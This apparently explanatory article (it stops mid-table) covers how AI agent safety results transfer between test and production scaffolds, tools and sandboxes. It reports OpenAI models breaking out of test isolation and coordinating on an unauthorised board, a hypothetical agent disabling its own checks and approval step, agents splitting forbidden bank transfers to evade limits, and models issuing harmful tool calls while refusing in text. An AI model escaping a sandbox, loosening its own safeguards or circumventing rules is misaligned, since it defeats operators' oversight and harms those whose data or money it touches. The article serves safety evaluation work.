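# Testing whether AI agents behave safely across different tools, interfaces and sandboxes

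## What makes up an agent's environment, and what changes before production?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a web search, a command line or a database client, and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate office systems. Before release, companies usually test agents on prepared tasks, with stand-ins for some of the tools and on a computer with restricted access. In production, the agent does real work and its actions affect real people or systems. Production differs from the test in many small ways and sometimes in large ones, and these differences can change the agent's behaviour. Transfer is the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another. Judging it takes some care because an agent's behaviour depends on more than which model it uses.

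### The agent loop

A language model alone receives and produces text. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) explains that without a loop the system answers once and stops, and without a tool interface it can neither perceive nor change anything outside its own text. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, supplies both the loop and the tool interface. Many authors call this software a harness, sometimes with a slightly different boundary.

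The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is typical. It first writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any request, and connects the tools. It then assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. If the reply is a final answer, the run ends. If the reply is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, the scaffold carries out the call and collects the result. Before the next turn, it checks whether the history has grown long enough to need compressing. An agent does everything by repeating this loop, and the full record of one run is called its trajectory.

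The model only emits a tool name and some arguments, and other software acts on them. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as a problem of choosing actions step by step with incomplete information. The hidden state of the world includes the user's actual intention, the real code behind every tool and the health of every service. The agent observes only the prompt, the list of tools with their descriptions, and the outputs of earlier calls, and it chooses each action based on that history. A change in the environment can therefore alter the agent's behaviour only if it shows up in what the agent reads, but even a change the agent can't see can alter the consequences of its actions. For example, an agent that deletes a thousand live records may read the same message as when it called a mock tool, a stand-in that deletes nothing.

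### The parts of a configuration

A configuration is a specific combination of model version, scaffold, prompts, tool interfaces, permissions and sandbox. Any test of an agent tests such a combination. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) makes the same point about the model and the scaffold. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the scaffold into eight components that someone could record and compare across products. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they call it a hypothesis that the division also applies to other kinds of work.

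The model version, which everyone reports, does not determine much on its own. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of the 50 tasks in SWE-Bench Mobile, a test of mobile-app programming, under one scaffold and 12% under another. Those figures measure ability, not safety, and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal, but they show how much results can differ for the same model. Developers also train models together with particular scaffolds, which is another reason to be wary of swapping scaffolds.

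The system prompt is often not a fixed document. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the scaffold builds it from modules: a persona, memory from earlier sessions, advice on using each tool, facts about the machine, behavioural rules and special skills. A change to any module changes the prompt, even if nobody edits the prompt itself. A rule in the prompt is only text that the model reads. Gertler and colleagues distinguish such guidance from enforced limits, which need a control the model cannot waive.

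The tool interface consists of the names, descriptions, parameters and response formats through which the agent sees a tool. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take by itself, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. The sandbox is the restricted computing environment that limits what any action can reach. Gertler and colleagues give a good reason to treat permissions and the sandbox separately. A perfectly isolated process can still destroy data inside its own workspace, which is a failure of permissions in an intact sandbox, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox.

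The environment also includes the data the agent works on, the users who instruct it and the monitoring that records or interrupts it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes an action as passing through parameter formats, permissions, sandboxes and controls on side effects before it has any result. A team can change any of these without changing the model.

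A configuration can also change during a run, because some coding agents can edit their own tools and settings. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that loosens a check on its output, then gives a new tool write access, then switches off the approval step for that tool. Each edit looks minor. They propose recording the configuration at release, at the start of a run, at every material change and at the end, because a record made only at release would include none of these edits.

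### One task in three settings

In a hypothetical example, a company wants an agent to remove customer records more than seven years old. The team builds the agent with a mock tool, tests it on a copy of the database in a container (an isolated workspace with its own files and processes), and then gives the agent live credentials.

| Part | Development | Testing | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Latest available | One fixed release | Same release, until the provider updates it |
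| Scaffold | Short script | Test runner with a limit of 30 steps | Product with retries and resumable sessions |
| System prompt | Two lines | Full draft | Full draft plus company instructions and memory |
| Tool interface | Mock deletion tool | Real database client | Database client among forty other tools |
| Permissions | Everything automatic | Everything automatic, since no person is present | Approval for deletions above 1,000 rows |
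| Sandbox | None, as the mock touches nothing | Container without network access | Company network, live credentials |
| Data | Ten invented rows | Last month's copy, customer table only | Live tables, with invoices linked to customers |
| Users | The developer | A script with fixed requests | Staff in several countries |
| Monitoring | Developer reads every run | Full trajectory and final database state | Logs, with occasional spot checks |

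The mock tool shows the team whether the agent picks the right tool and writes a sensible date condition, but not what a wrong condition would delete. The container is better because the tester can count the records a bad deletion removes and then restore the copy in a minute. However, the test copy contains only the customer table, whereas the live database may have a rule that deleting a customer also deletes the linked invoices. A command that deletes only customer records in the test could therefore also delete the company's invoices in production.

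By the time the agent reaches production, every row of the table has changed or can change, and some of the changes reduce risk. The approval step exists only in production, where it would stop a large mistaken deletion. In a much more serious case, the test configuration was also more dangerous than the product. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during cybersecurity tests, which ran without the safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a later evaluation the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under the production scaffold and system prompt. That is the developer's own figure from one evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues rightly warn against reading it as a general multiplier.

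### The gap between simulation and reality

Robotics researchers met this problem long before language-model agents existed, because they train robots in simulators and then watch them stumble on real floors. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into its next action. ψ is any measure of how the agent performs, ψ_s is its value in the simulator, and ψ_r is its value in the real environment. If ψ is the share of runs without harm, and it is 99.8% in the simulator and 98% in production, then G is 1.8 percentage points. If ψ is instead the share of runs with harm, G is −1.8 percentage points, so the sign of G can be interpreted only once ψ is defined.

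The formula has two conditions that are easy to break. First, Da and colleagues require that people calibrate the measure and apply it identically in testing and production. In the database example, the tester inspects the final state after every run, while in production the company may hear of a wrong deletion only when a customer complains. The production harm rate would then look lower than it is. Second, π must stay the same. If the team rewrote the system prompt between test and release, subtracting one number from the other cannot separate the effect of changing the agent from the effect of changing its surroundings.

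*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to agents built on language models. It is a position paper that takes its measurements from other work, and it is useful for how it classifies the sources of the gap. It traces the gap to four ways two environments can differ: observation, action, transition and reward. These correspond to the elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice.

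Observation covers what the agent reads. Test requests tend to be clean and in English, while real ones contain typos, irrelevant material and other languages. Liu and colleagues cite a study of tool calls in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then copied Chinese values into parameters where the software expected English. Dates would cause similar errors for the database agent. An employee who types 03/04/2019 may mean March 4 or April 3, and the agent has to choose one as the cut-off.

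The available actions can also differ. A simulated robot often has a few simplified movements, while a real one has a continuous range. A software agent's actions are its tools, and production tends to have more of them, with overlapping names and purposes. An agent tested with one deletion tool may find two more in production, one that archives records and another that erases them from the backups as well.

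Transition is how the environment responds to an action. Mock tools usually succeed immediately and return complete results. Real services time out, return partial answers or refuse requests when there are too many, and such faults cut the accuracy of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested by roughly 30%. Safety depends on what the agent does after a fault. Suppose it asks the live database to delete the oldest 10,000 records, and the deletion succeeds but the confirmation is lost. If the agent sends the command again, it deletes the next 10,000. This problem never occurs in tests with a mock tool that always confirms.

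Reward shapes an agent during training, but in a test of a finished agent it is only what the tester counts as success. A mismatch in reward therefore distorts the score but, unlike other mismatches, usually doesn't change the agent's behaviour, unless the agent reasons about how it will be graded. For example, a test script might pass any run that leaves no record older than seven years, even if the agent deleted records that a court had told the company to preserve. A test can also fail good behaviour. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

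### Exposure and response

Suppose now that the database agent does more harm in production than in the test. It does not follow that the agent behaves worse there. The harm rate is a product:

share of runs with harm = share of runs that reach a risky situation × share of those in which the agent errs

The first factor is exposure, which is how often the agent reaches a risky situation, such as a deletion condition that also matches records the company must keep. If 2% of test runs reach such a situation and the agent errs in 10% of those, harm occurs in 0.2% of runs. Live data are messier, so perhaps 20% of production runs reach one. Harm then occurs in 2% of runs, a tenfold increase, even though the agent behaves the same way in those situations.

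The agent's response can also change, for instance because the production prompt stresses speed or because something in the test revealed that it was a test. Exposure might stay at 2% while the error rate rises from 10% to 40%, which gives a harm rate of 0.8%. Both changes can happen together, and with exposure at 20% and an error rate of 40%, the harm rate is 8%.

A rise in exposure and a change in the agent's response need different remedies. If exposure rose, the team can narrow the credentials, flag the protected records or ask for approval more often. If the response changed, the team has to find out which part of the configuration changed it. The total harm rate can't distinguish the two causes, so a test has to count risky situations as well as harms. Low exposure can also cause a test to miss harm that would occur in production. At a harm rate of 0.2%, a test of 500 independent runs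 has about a 37% chance of showing no harm. The same number of runs in production would lead to about ten harmful deletions.

OpenAI's account of its July incident describes something close to a real case of uneven exposure. ExploitGym, one of the tests, had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. This figure counts tasks, not harmful runs, so it doesn't give a rate of harm, but it suggests that most of the trouble began with tasks the agents could not solve. A test with few such tasks would have given the same agents fewer occasions for trouble.

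Exposure and error rate can't be separated as cleanly as the arithmetic implies. Exposure depends partly on the agent, because one that looks for extra credentials will reach more risky situations than one that uses only what it has. It also depends on how the tester defines "risky". If situations in production are harder than those in the test but both are labelled risky, the error rate will rise even though the agent would handle any given situation the same way.

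### Task success and safety

Task success and safety are hard to combine in one score because an agent can achieve either without the other. An agent asked to remove old records could refuse to delete anything, which is harmless but useless, or it could remove them all and delete the invoices too. Weighted scoring, one of the options Anthropic lists, would let high marks for removing the records make up for the lost invoices.

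An agent's report of what it did has to be checked against the environment. Anthropic separates the transcript, where an agent may state that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. A safety check also has to cover the records that should not have changed. Descript, whose agent edits video, tests for "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". The first of these needs to be counted separately. How the agent completed the task also needs checking, because an agent can reach a correct final state using a password it should not have used. After its incident, OpenAI said it was extending the graders that assess how an agent completed a task and give credit for stopping safely when a task is broken.

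Some tests reward behaviour that would be dangerous elsewhere. In the part of their benchmark that simulates tool faults, Zhou and colleagues give full credit to a model that responds to an error by calling the correct tool again. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but the same behaviour deleted the second 10,000 records.

Retries can also raise an agent's success rate while making harm more likely. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. But if each attempt also carries a 2% chance of harm, the chance of harm across all three is nearly 6%. Better tools and scaffolds can have a similar effect. An agent that cannot work out how to connect to a database will do no harm there during testing, but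 it could once someone fixes the connection.

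## Does the same model act as safely under a different scaffold or response format?

Developers often test a model's safety by asking it questions directly and scoring the answers, then build the same model into an agent. The scores apply to the agent only if the model behaves the same way inside a scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption scaffold-generalization and argues that nobody has shown it to hold. One reason for doubt is that a model inside a scaffold reads far more text, and more complicated text, than one answering a questionnaire. The paper describes its own evidence as preliminary. Larger experiments from 2026 provide better evidence, although the largest measures what models answer rather than what they do.

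### Six models under three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models, directly and through three scaffolds. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in the versions available in February 2026. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

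The questions came from four sets. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages, many of which don't contain the answer, in which case the right reply is that there isn't enough information. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A set drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. In the sycophancy set, the user describes themselves or states an opinion, and the model loses the point if it picks the answer that suits the user. All are multiple-choice except the XSTest and OR-Bench set, where a second model judged the replies.

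A direct call sends the model the question once and takes its answer. The ReAct scaffold lets the model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. Its tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that covers only the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises any unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content in the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise the answer once. The map-reduce scaffold has the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call and combine the answers.

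With direct calls, 75.9% of answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. An equivalence test showed that both differences from direct calls were within the preset margin of ±2 percentage points. With map-reduce, the safe share was 68.6%, which is 7.3 points lower than with direct calls (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

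The ReAct result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 24% of the ReAct runs with usable records contain a tool call. The scaffold called the model again only if the model had used a tool, so in the other runs "ReAct" was a single model call with a longer prompt. It is reassuring that a longer prompt changed so little, but a company can't learn much from this about an agent that searches the web or edits files.

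In the multi-agent average, on the other hand, real changes cancel out. With a critic present, accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, because models more often avoided naming a person. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 83.5% to 87.6%. A follow-up test kept the number of calls at four and varied only the review instructions. A mild instruction changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, while one that strongly emphasized bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. These results were not tested for significance, but they suggest that the wording inside a scaffold matters more than the number of steps.

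### How map-reduce dropped the answer options

In a made-up example in the style of BBQ, Robert and Margaret both phoned a helpdesk, and the question is which of them was bad with computers. The options are (A) Robert, (B) not answerable and (C) Margaret. The passage gives no grounds for choosing either person, so B is the safe answer.

Under map-reduce, the model first receives the whole item with a general instruction to break it into sub-tasks. It might write "What does the passage report about each person?" and "Who is more likely to struggle with computers?" The scaffold sends each sub-question to a separate call of the same model, called a worker, which receives only that sub-question and some standing instructions, not the original item. The worker with the second sub-question therefore has neither the passage nor option B, and it may well reply with a stereotype. A final call, the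 reducer, receives the original item with its options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter. The reducer can still pick B, but its input now includes a confident answer that supports a different option.

Gringras traced this loss by logging the text of every call in 150 map-reduce runs. Option markers appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, since some of the questions had no options. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third, then again in 75 of the 150 inputs to the reducer. Words from the system prompt reached every worker, but most of the user's message did not. If the database agent from the previous section worked this way, a rule about legally protected records would probably reach the workers if it were in the system prompt, but might not if an employee had typed it into the request.

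A second experiment put the answer options back into every worker's prompt, using 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus gave 189 safe answers with direct calls, 157 under map-reduce and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. In the same order, DeepSeek gave 162, 101 and 141, GPT-5.2 gave 176, 146 and 158, and Llama 4 gave 158, 143 and 143. The missing options therefore probably explain most of the loss for Opus and DeepSeek, some of it for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4. The experiment can't measure their effect exactly, because the restored version also told the workers to consider the options.

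Longer reasoning does not explain the drop in accuracy well. When the models reasoned at length about an intact question, their accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30.0 points on the same items. The size of the drop also depends on how map-reduce is implemented. In a design from LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, accuracy fell 4 points with this design and 28 points with the experiment's own version. Reporting only that an agent "uses map-reduce" therefore omits the detail that mattered most, which is whether the workers see the original question.

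Gringras also gave five models the same complete questions with and without answer options, and the models answered safely more often in free text. Without options, safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. The harm in map-reduce seems to come from answering fragments and then converting the result into a letter, although the experiments don't isolate that step.

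Part of the gap between formats may come from the grading, because a program read the chosen letters while a judge model graded the free text. The format still matters when comparing models, because it changed which one ranked higher. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus when given options (57.1% to 42.1%), but less often in free text (60.0% to 75.0%). Agents in production seldom choose between lettered options, so the free-text ranking is probably more relevant.

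### What the average hides

The table gives each model's share of safe answers across all the question sets, the change in that share under map-reduce in percentage points, and the model's share of non-sycophantic answers.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change under map-reduce | Non-sycophantic, direct | Non-sycophantic, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
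| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | no data | no data |

Pooled over the five models with data, sycophancy barely changed under map-reduce. Yet on the same items Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The two models were 38 points apart with direct calls and 2.4 points apart under map-reduce. A company that picked Opus for its resistance to flattery and then deployed it in this scaffold would have lost nearly all of that advantage over Llama. (Gemini has no sycophancy data because the answers turned out to come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is easy to test the wrong configuration without noticing.)

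One possible cause is that some models copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did so in 50.4% of items and Llama in 25.8%. When Opus's sub-questions contained these details, it gave a non-sycophantic answer 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. This analysis was post hoc, and the items where such copying is more likely may also be harder.

The combined XSTest and OR-Bench score rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce because the models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests (83.2%, down from 94.4%), which most people would call a loss of safety even though the average score went up.

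The scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, while the choice of question set explains 15.1%. These figures are weak evidence that scaffolds hardly matter, or that a team with a limited budget should spend it on more benchmarks. The 0.5% is mostly the 7.3-point fall in the safety rate under map-reduce, expressed on a different scale. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% are safe, so the total variance is roughly 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19. The four pooled rates (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009 around their mean, which is a little under 0.5% of that total. The 15.1% is larger mainly because the sycophancy items are much harder for models than the bias items, which is of little use to someone choosing a scaffold.

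Opposite changes also cancel out in the 0.5% figure, as they do in the averages. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst configurations were 47.5 points apart. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, which I think is consistent with the small share of variance. Knowing only that an agent has a scaffold tells a buyer little about its safety, but the particular scaffold can make a large difference for a particular model and task. The data don't support a single overall safety score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated reliability of such a score for comparing models was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

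The study's benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy, and none of the answers could delete a file or move money. Opus 4.6 also did much of the work on the test software, so small choices about prompts or answer formats could have favoured it. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items. With Opus excluded from the results, map-reduce still lowers scores by 5.6 points, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

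Scoring is another source of error. Under map-reduce, Opus lost 14.7 points on the multiple-choice sets, but 10.7 when answers the software couldn't read are excluded. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, a bug that treated the pronoun "I" as an answer letter widened the gap between two products from 15 points to 48. An error of that size would obscure most of the scaffold effects in the study. The main statistical checks missed the bug, and Gringras found it by reading the raw outputs.

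### Judging an action unsafe and declining to take it

An agent may also correctly call an action unsafe when asked but take it when nobody asks, a failure that no questionnaire would reveal. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this difference.

The test has 300 pairs of situations. In each pair, the task, the earlier observations and the proposed tool call are identical, and only one fact differs. For example, an agent is about to send an outside recipient a data file, which contains regional totals in the safe version and individual medical fields in the unsafe one. Other pairs vary whether a record authorises the action, whether a rule permits it, or whether it falls within the agreed purpose.

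The researchers presented each situation to six models in three ways. In the judgement format, the model had to answer ALLOW or BLOCK. In the restricted-choice format, it acted as the agent but could only make the proposed call or stop. In the open-first-action format, it continued the task and could make the call, do something else or stop.

They then measured how much the one changed fact affected the response, and called this sensitivity:

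judgement sensitivity = P(block | unsafe) − P(block | safe)

action sensitivity = P(proposed call | safe) − P(proposed call | unsafe)

The second formula applies to both the restricted choice and the open action. A model that always tells the two versions apart scores 100 points, and a model that ignores the fact scores 0.

GLM-4.7-Flash's sensitivity varied widely with the response format. As a judge, it blocked 59.4% of the unsafe versions and 0.6% of the safe ones, for a sensitivity of 58.8. With the restricted choice, it made the proposed call in 92.2% of safe cases and 56.1% of unsafe ones, for a sensitivity of 36.1. With an open first action, it made the call in 100.0% of safe cases and 98.3% of unsafe ones, and sensitivity fell to 1.7. If it had acted on its own verdicts as a judge, it would have made the call in only about 41% of the unsafe cases.

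A low sensitivity is ambiguous because a model that refused everything would also score 0. The table therefore adds a raw rate, the share of unsafe cases in which each model made the proposed call as an open first action.

| Model | Judgement | Restricted choice | Open first action | Unsafe calls made, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 58.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 59.6% |
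| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 | 98.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 74.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 | 89.2% |

Every model became less sensitive as the question came closer to ordinary agent work, but the drop varied too much to account for by discounting judgement scores by a fixed amount. GLM scored higher than Mistral when judging but far lower when acting as an agent. Across the 24 combinations of model and type of fact, judgement had a rank correlation of 0.817 with restricted choice but only 0.470 with open action.

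Several models stayed most sensitive to explicit rules when they had to act rather than judge. When the changed fact was a rule forbidding the operation, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax kept a sensitivity of more than 70 points even in open action, and Gemma kept 54.7. DeepSeek fell from 88.3 as a judge to 5.8, and GLM from 87.2 to 4.4. Facts about consequences, such as the medical fields in the file, influenced action less in most models. A team might therefore do better to write "do not send files with medical fields" into the agent's instructions than to rely on it to notice the fields, though neither would have helped much with DeepSeek or GLM.

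#### Why the restricted choice gave safer results

In the restricted choice, the model had fewer options than in the open action and was also told that it was only making a decision, that no tool would run and that no further turn would follow. Chen and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by testing all four combinations. The decision-only wording raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points on average.

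Limiting the options had no consistent effect. With ordinary wording, GLM's sensitivity was 0.1 with two choices and 3.1 with an open choice, so the wording explains almost all of its better performance at the checkpoint. Under the same ordinary wording, an open choice lowered DeepSeek's sensitivity from 42.1 to 9.7 and raised Mistral's from 19.9 to 38.2. The models took only 111 alternative actions in 43,200 trials, and the study doesn't explain why such a rarely used option changed behaviour this much.

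A scaffold could pause before each risky tool call and ask the model whether to go ahead. Based on these results, this would probably help, but GLM still made 56.1% of the unsafe calls at such a checkpoint, so the pause could not replace a permission requirement that the model cannot waive. A test that includes the pause would also overestimate the safety of a product without it.

Two human reviewers checked 120 of the pairs, and both passed 105 on every criterion. Their most common doubt was whether the unsafe version was clearly unsafe. Unclear pairs could lower all the sensitivities, but they can't explain the drop from judgement to action, because the pairs are the same throughout. A more serious problem is that the models are asked about safety in the judgement prompts, but in the open prompt they are asked for the correct next action and told that the agent works in an inert mock sandbox.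 A model could reasonably be more willing to make a harmful call when the call can't do real harm. None of the six models comes from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The test also records only the first action, and no tool ran. It can't distinguish a model that would have noticed and reversed its mistake a step later from one that would have carried on. A model that stopped at the first step might also have done something harmful at the fifth, so the harm rate over a whole run could be higher or lower than these figures.

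### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares a chatbot with an agent given the same instructions. Both work for a simulated bank that forbids any single transfer over $1,000 and forbids splitting a larger payment into smaller ones. The chatbot can only write text, while the agent has one tool that transfers money and another that writes to a log.

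The study used two open-weight models that were old by 2026, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Its 1,500 runs covered five kinds of request. Some were plain, some described the transfer as an internal adjustment, some needed arithmetic first, some claimed administrative authority, and some described an emergency. None of the requests was an attack. The text-only column gives the share of replies with advice that broke the rules, and the other columns give the share of runs in which the model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

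| Request | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic first | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama gave no rule-breaking advice as a chatbot. In one example, a user asked to transfer $2,000. The chatbot refused because the amount was over the limit, but the agent offered to make two $1,000 transfers instead, then made them.

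The study reports that violations rise from 0% without tools to as much as 85% with them. But a chatbot without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so its 0% is true by design. It is fairer to compare the agent's actions with what the chatbot wrote. Mistral broke the rules in up to 18% of those replies, so the abstract is wrong to claim that both models complied perfectly. For emergencies, Mistral's rate was 18% with or without tools. The gap between the two setups is still large for most other requests, and for Llama it is large even when the request is plain. Llama's rate was lowest for emergencies, although one might expect them to lead to the most violations.

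Yu and colleagues also ran the agent in two versions of the bank, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that let them through. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs in the blocking version, but completed one in only 41% of runs in the permissive version. They conclude that guardrails hid about half of the unsafe behaviour. I don't think the numbers support this, because the permissive version had no guardrail that could have stopped the other half. Counting attempts as well as completed harm is still sensible, since a block that works in the test may be missing in production. The study covers one task in one simulated bank, so its rates should not be applied to other work.

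Other studies find a similar gap with more models. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), all eight models refused less often when they could act through a tool than in conversation. Showing the models the tools but instructing them to answer in English prose was enough to produce 35% to 88% of that drop. A chat test with no tools in the prompt may therefore overestimate how often the same model would refuse in words as part of an agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which uses 2,304 matched prompts from four high-stakes fields, likewise finds that refusal in text does not reliably carry over to tool calls.

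A complete scaffold can make a model more or less safe. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tests models with and without the scaffolds of scientific agents on the same harmful requests. Some scaffolds made the model more compliant, some made it less compliant, and some had little effect. These results don't necessarily contradict the studies of tools, because a scaffold also adds its own prompts and checks, which may offset or add to the tools' effect.

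A model can refuse a request and act on it in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examines open-weight models that can call a search tool, and finds that 33.6% of the tool calls they made for harmful requests came with a genuine written refusal. The model had already sent the call when it declined. A grader who read only the reply would count these as refusals, and would need the record of tool calls to see the search.

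## What happens when tools are described differently, duplicated or fail?

An agent's behaviour can change with its scaffold even when its tools stay the same. Teams also often add tools, rename them and rewrite their descriptions, and live services fail in ways that mock tools seldom do. The agent may then make a different call even though the user wants the same thing.

### How an agent picks a tool

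The model picks a tool from the list in its prompt, using each tool's name, description and parameter schema, which specifies the values the tool needs and their types. It doesn't normally see the tool's code.

Each part of an entry can mislead the model. Zhou and colleagues collected bug reports of such failures. In one, two servers offered tools with the same name and OpenAI's agent toolkit hung. In another, a flight-search tool was described as returning "direct flights" but returned flights with one stop. A third tool gave "1h ago" as an example of a time, so agents sent that text, which the software behind the tool could not read. In the most worrying report, a misleading description of a search filter led the tool to return every record instead of the filtered ones, without any error. An agent that deletes whatever such a search returns could erase a whole customer table.

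Rewording a tool's description can change whether a model calls it, even if the new wording is accurate. In one test, a user wanted to book a meeting with all Tencent employees who weren't travelling, and the only useful tool listed an organisation's members. With the original description, a small model fetched the list. With a paraphrase, it made no call, reasoning that the tool was useless because it couldn't filter by travel.

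### Twenty-two disturbances

*AgentRobustBench*, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, measures how often such changes lead to a wrong call. The researchers took 199 tasks with known correct calls from five older benchmarks and applied 22 kinds of disturbance to produce 3,522 altered versions. They ran 21 models on these versions and used a program to compare each call with the expected one. Every disturbance is based on a bug report or a published study, although the researchers admit that four lack an exactly matching report.

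The disturbances fall into four groups, according to which part of the agent's surroundings they alter.

| What changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | The request has typos, such as "teh" for "the" | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | A second tool has the same name but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Information on cost and speed | The user wants a cheap option, and a tool with "Budget" in its name has a description that lists a higher cost | About 40 points |
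| The tool's reply | The first call returns a timeout message | About 30 points |

The average for noisy text understates the harm from typos. Typos alone lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model, while rewording the tool descriptions barely lowered them. The rewording result seems to conflict with *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable* (2025), which Zhou and colleagues cite for the finding that wording can change how often models use a tool by up to a factor of ten. The two results may be compatible, because most tasks in the benchmark offer only a few tools with different purposes, so a paraphrase seldom makes the wrong one look right. Wording probably matters more when several tools could do the job.

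The 40-point figure for misleading cost and speed information should be read with more caution. Models did tend to trust a name that suggested a low cost over a description that listed a higher one. But two of the six variants in this group add a tool with an abbreviated name and count only that tool as correct. In a published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The model calls `country_info.capital`, as it did successfully before, and scores zero because the expected tool is now `cou_info.cap`. The request doesn't mention cost or speed, and the call would presumably have returned the right answer.

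These two variants have a large effect on the average. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the study, lost 33 points across all six variants but only about 13 across the other four. Excluding the two variants makes less difference for a 3-billion-parameter model trained to use tools, whose loss falls from 45 points to 36. Misleading names are therefore a real problem for small models, but the average exaggerates the problem for at least one better model. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the undisturbed score includes 51 tasks to which the researchers did not apply these changes.

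### Requests in other languages

A request in another language causes far more errors than a typo. In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) translated the requests from an English benchmark of tool calls into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, but kept the tools and the expected parameter values in English. Liu and colleagues use the resulting error rates as an example of the gap between simulation and reality. The study covers 13 models, and the table gives the error rates of five.

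| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
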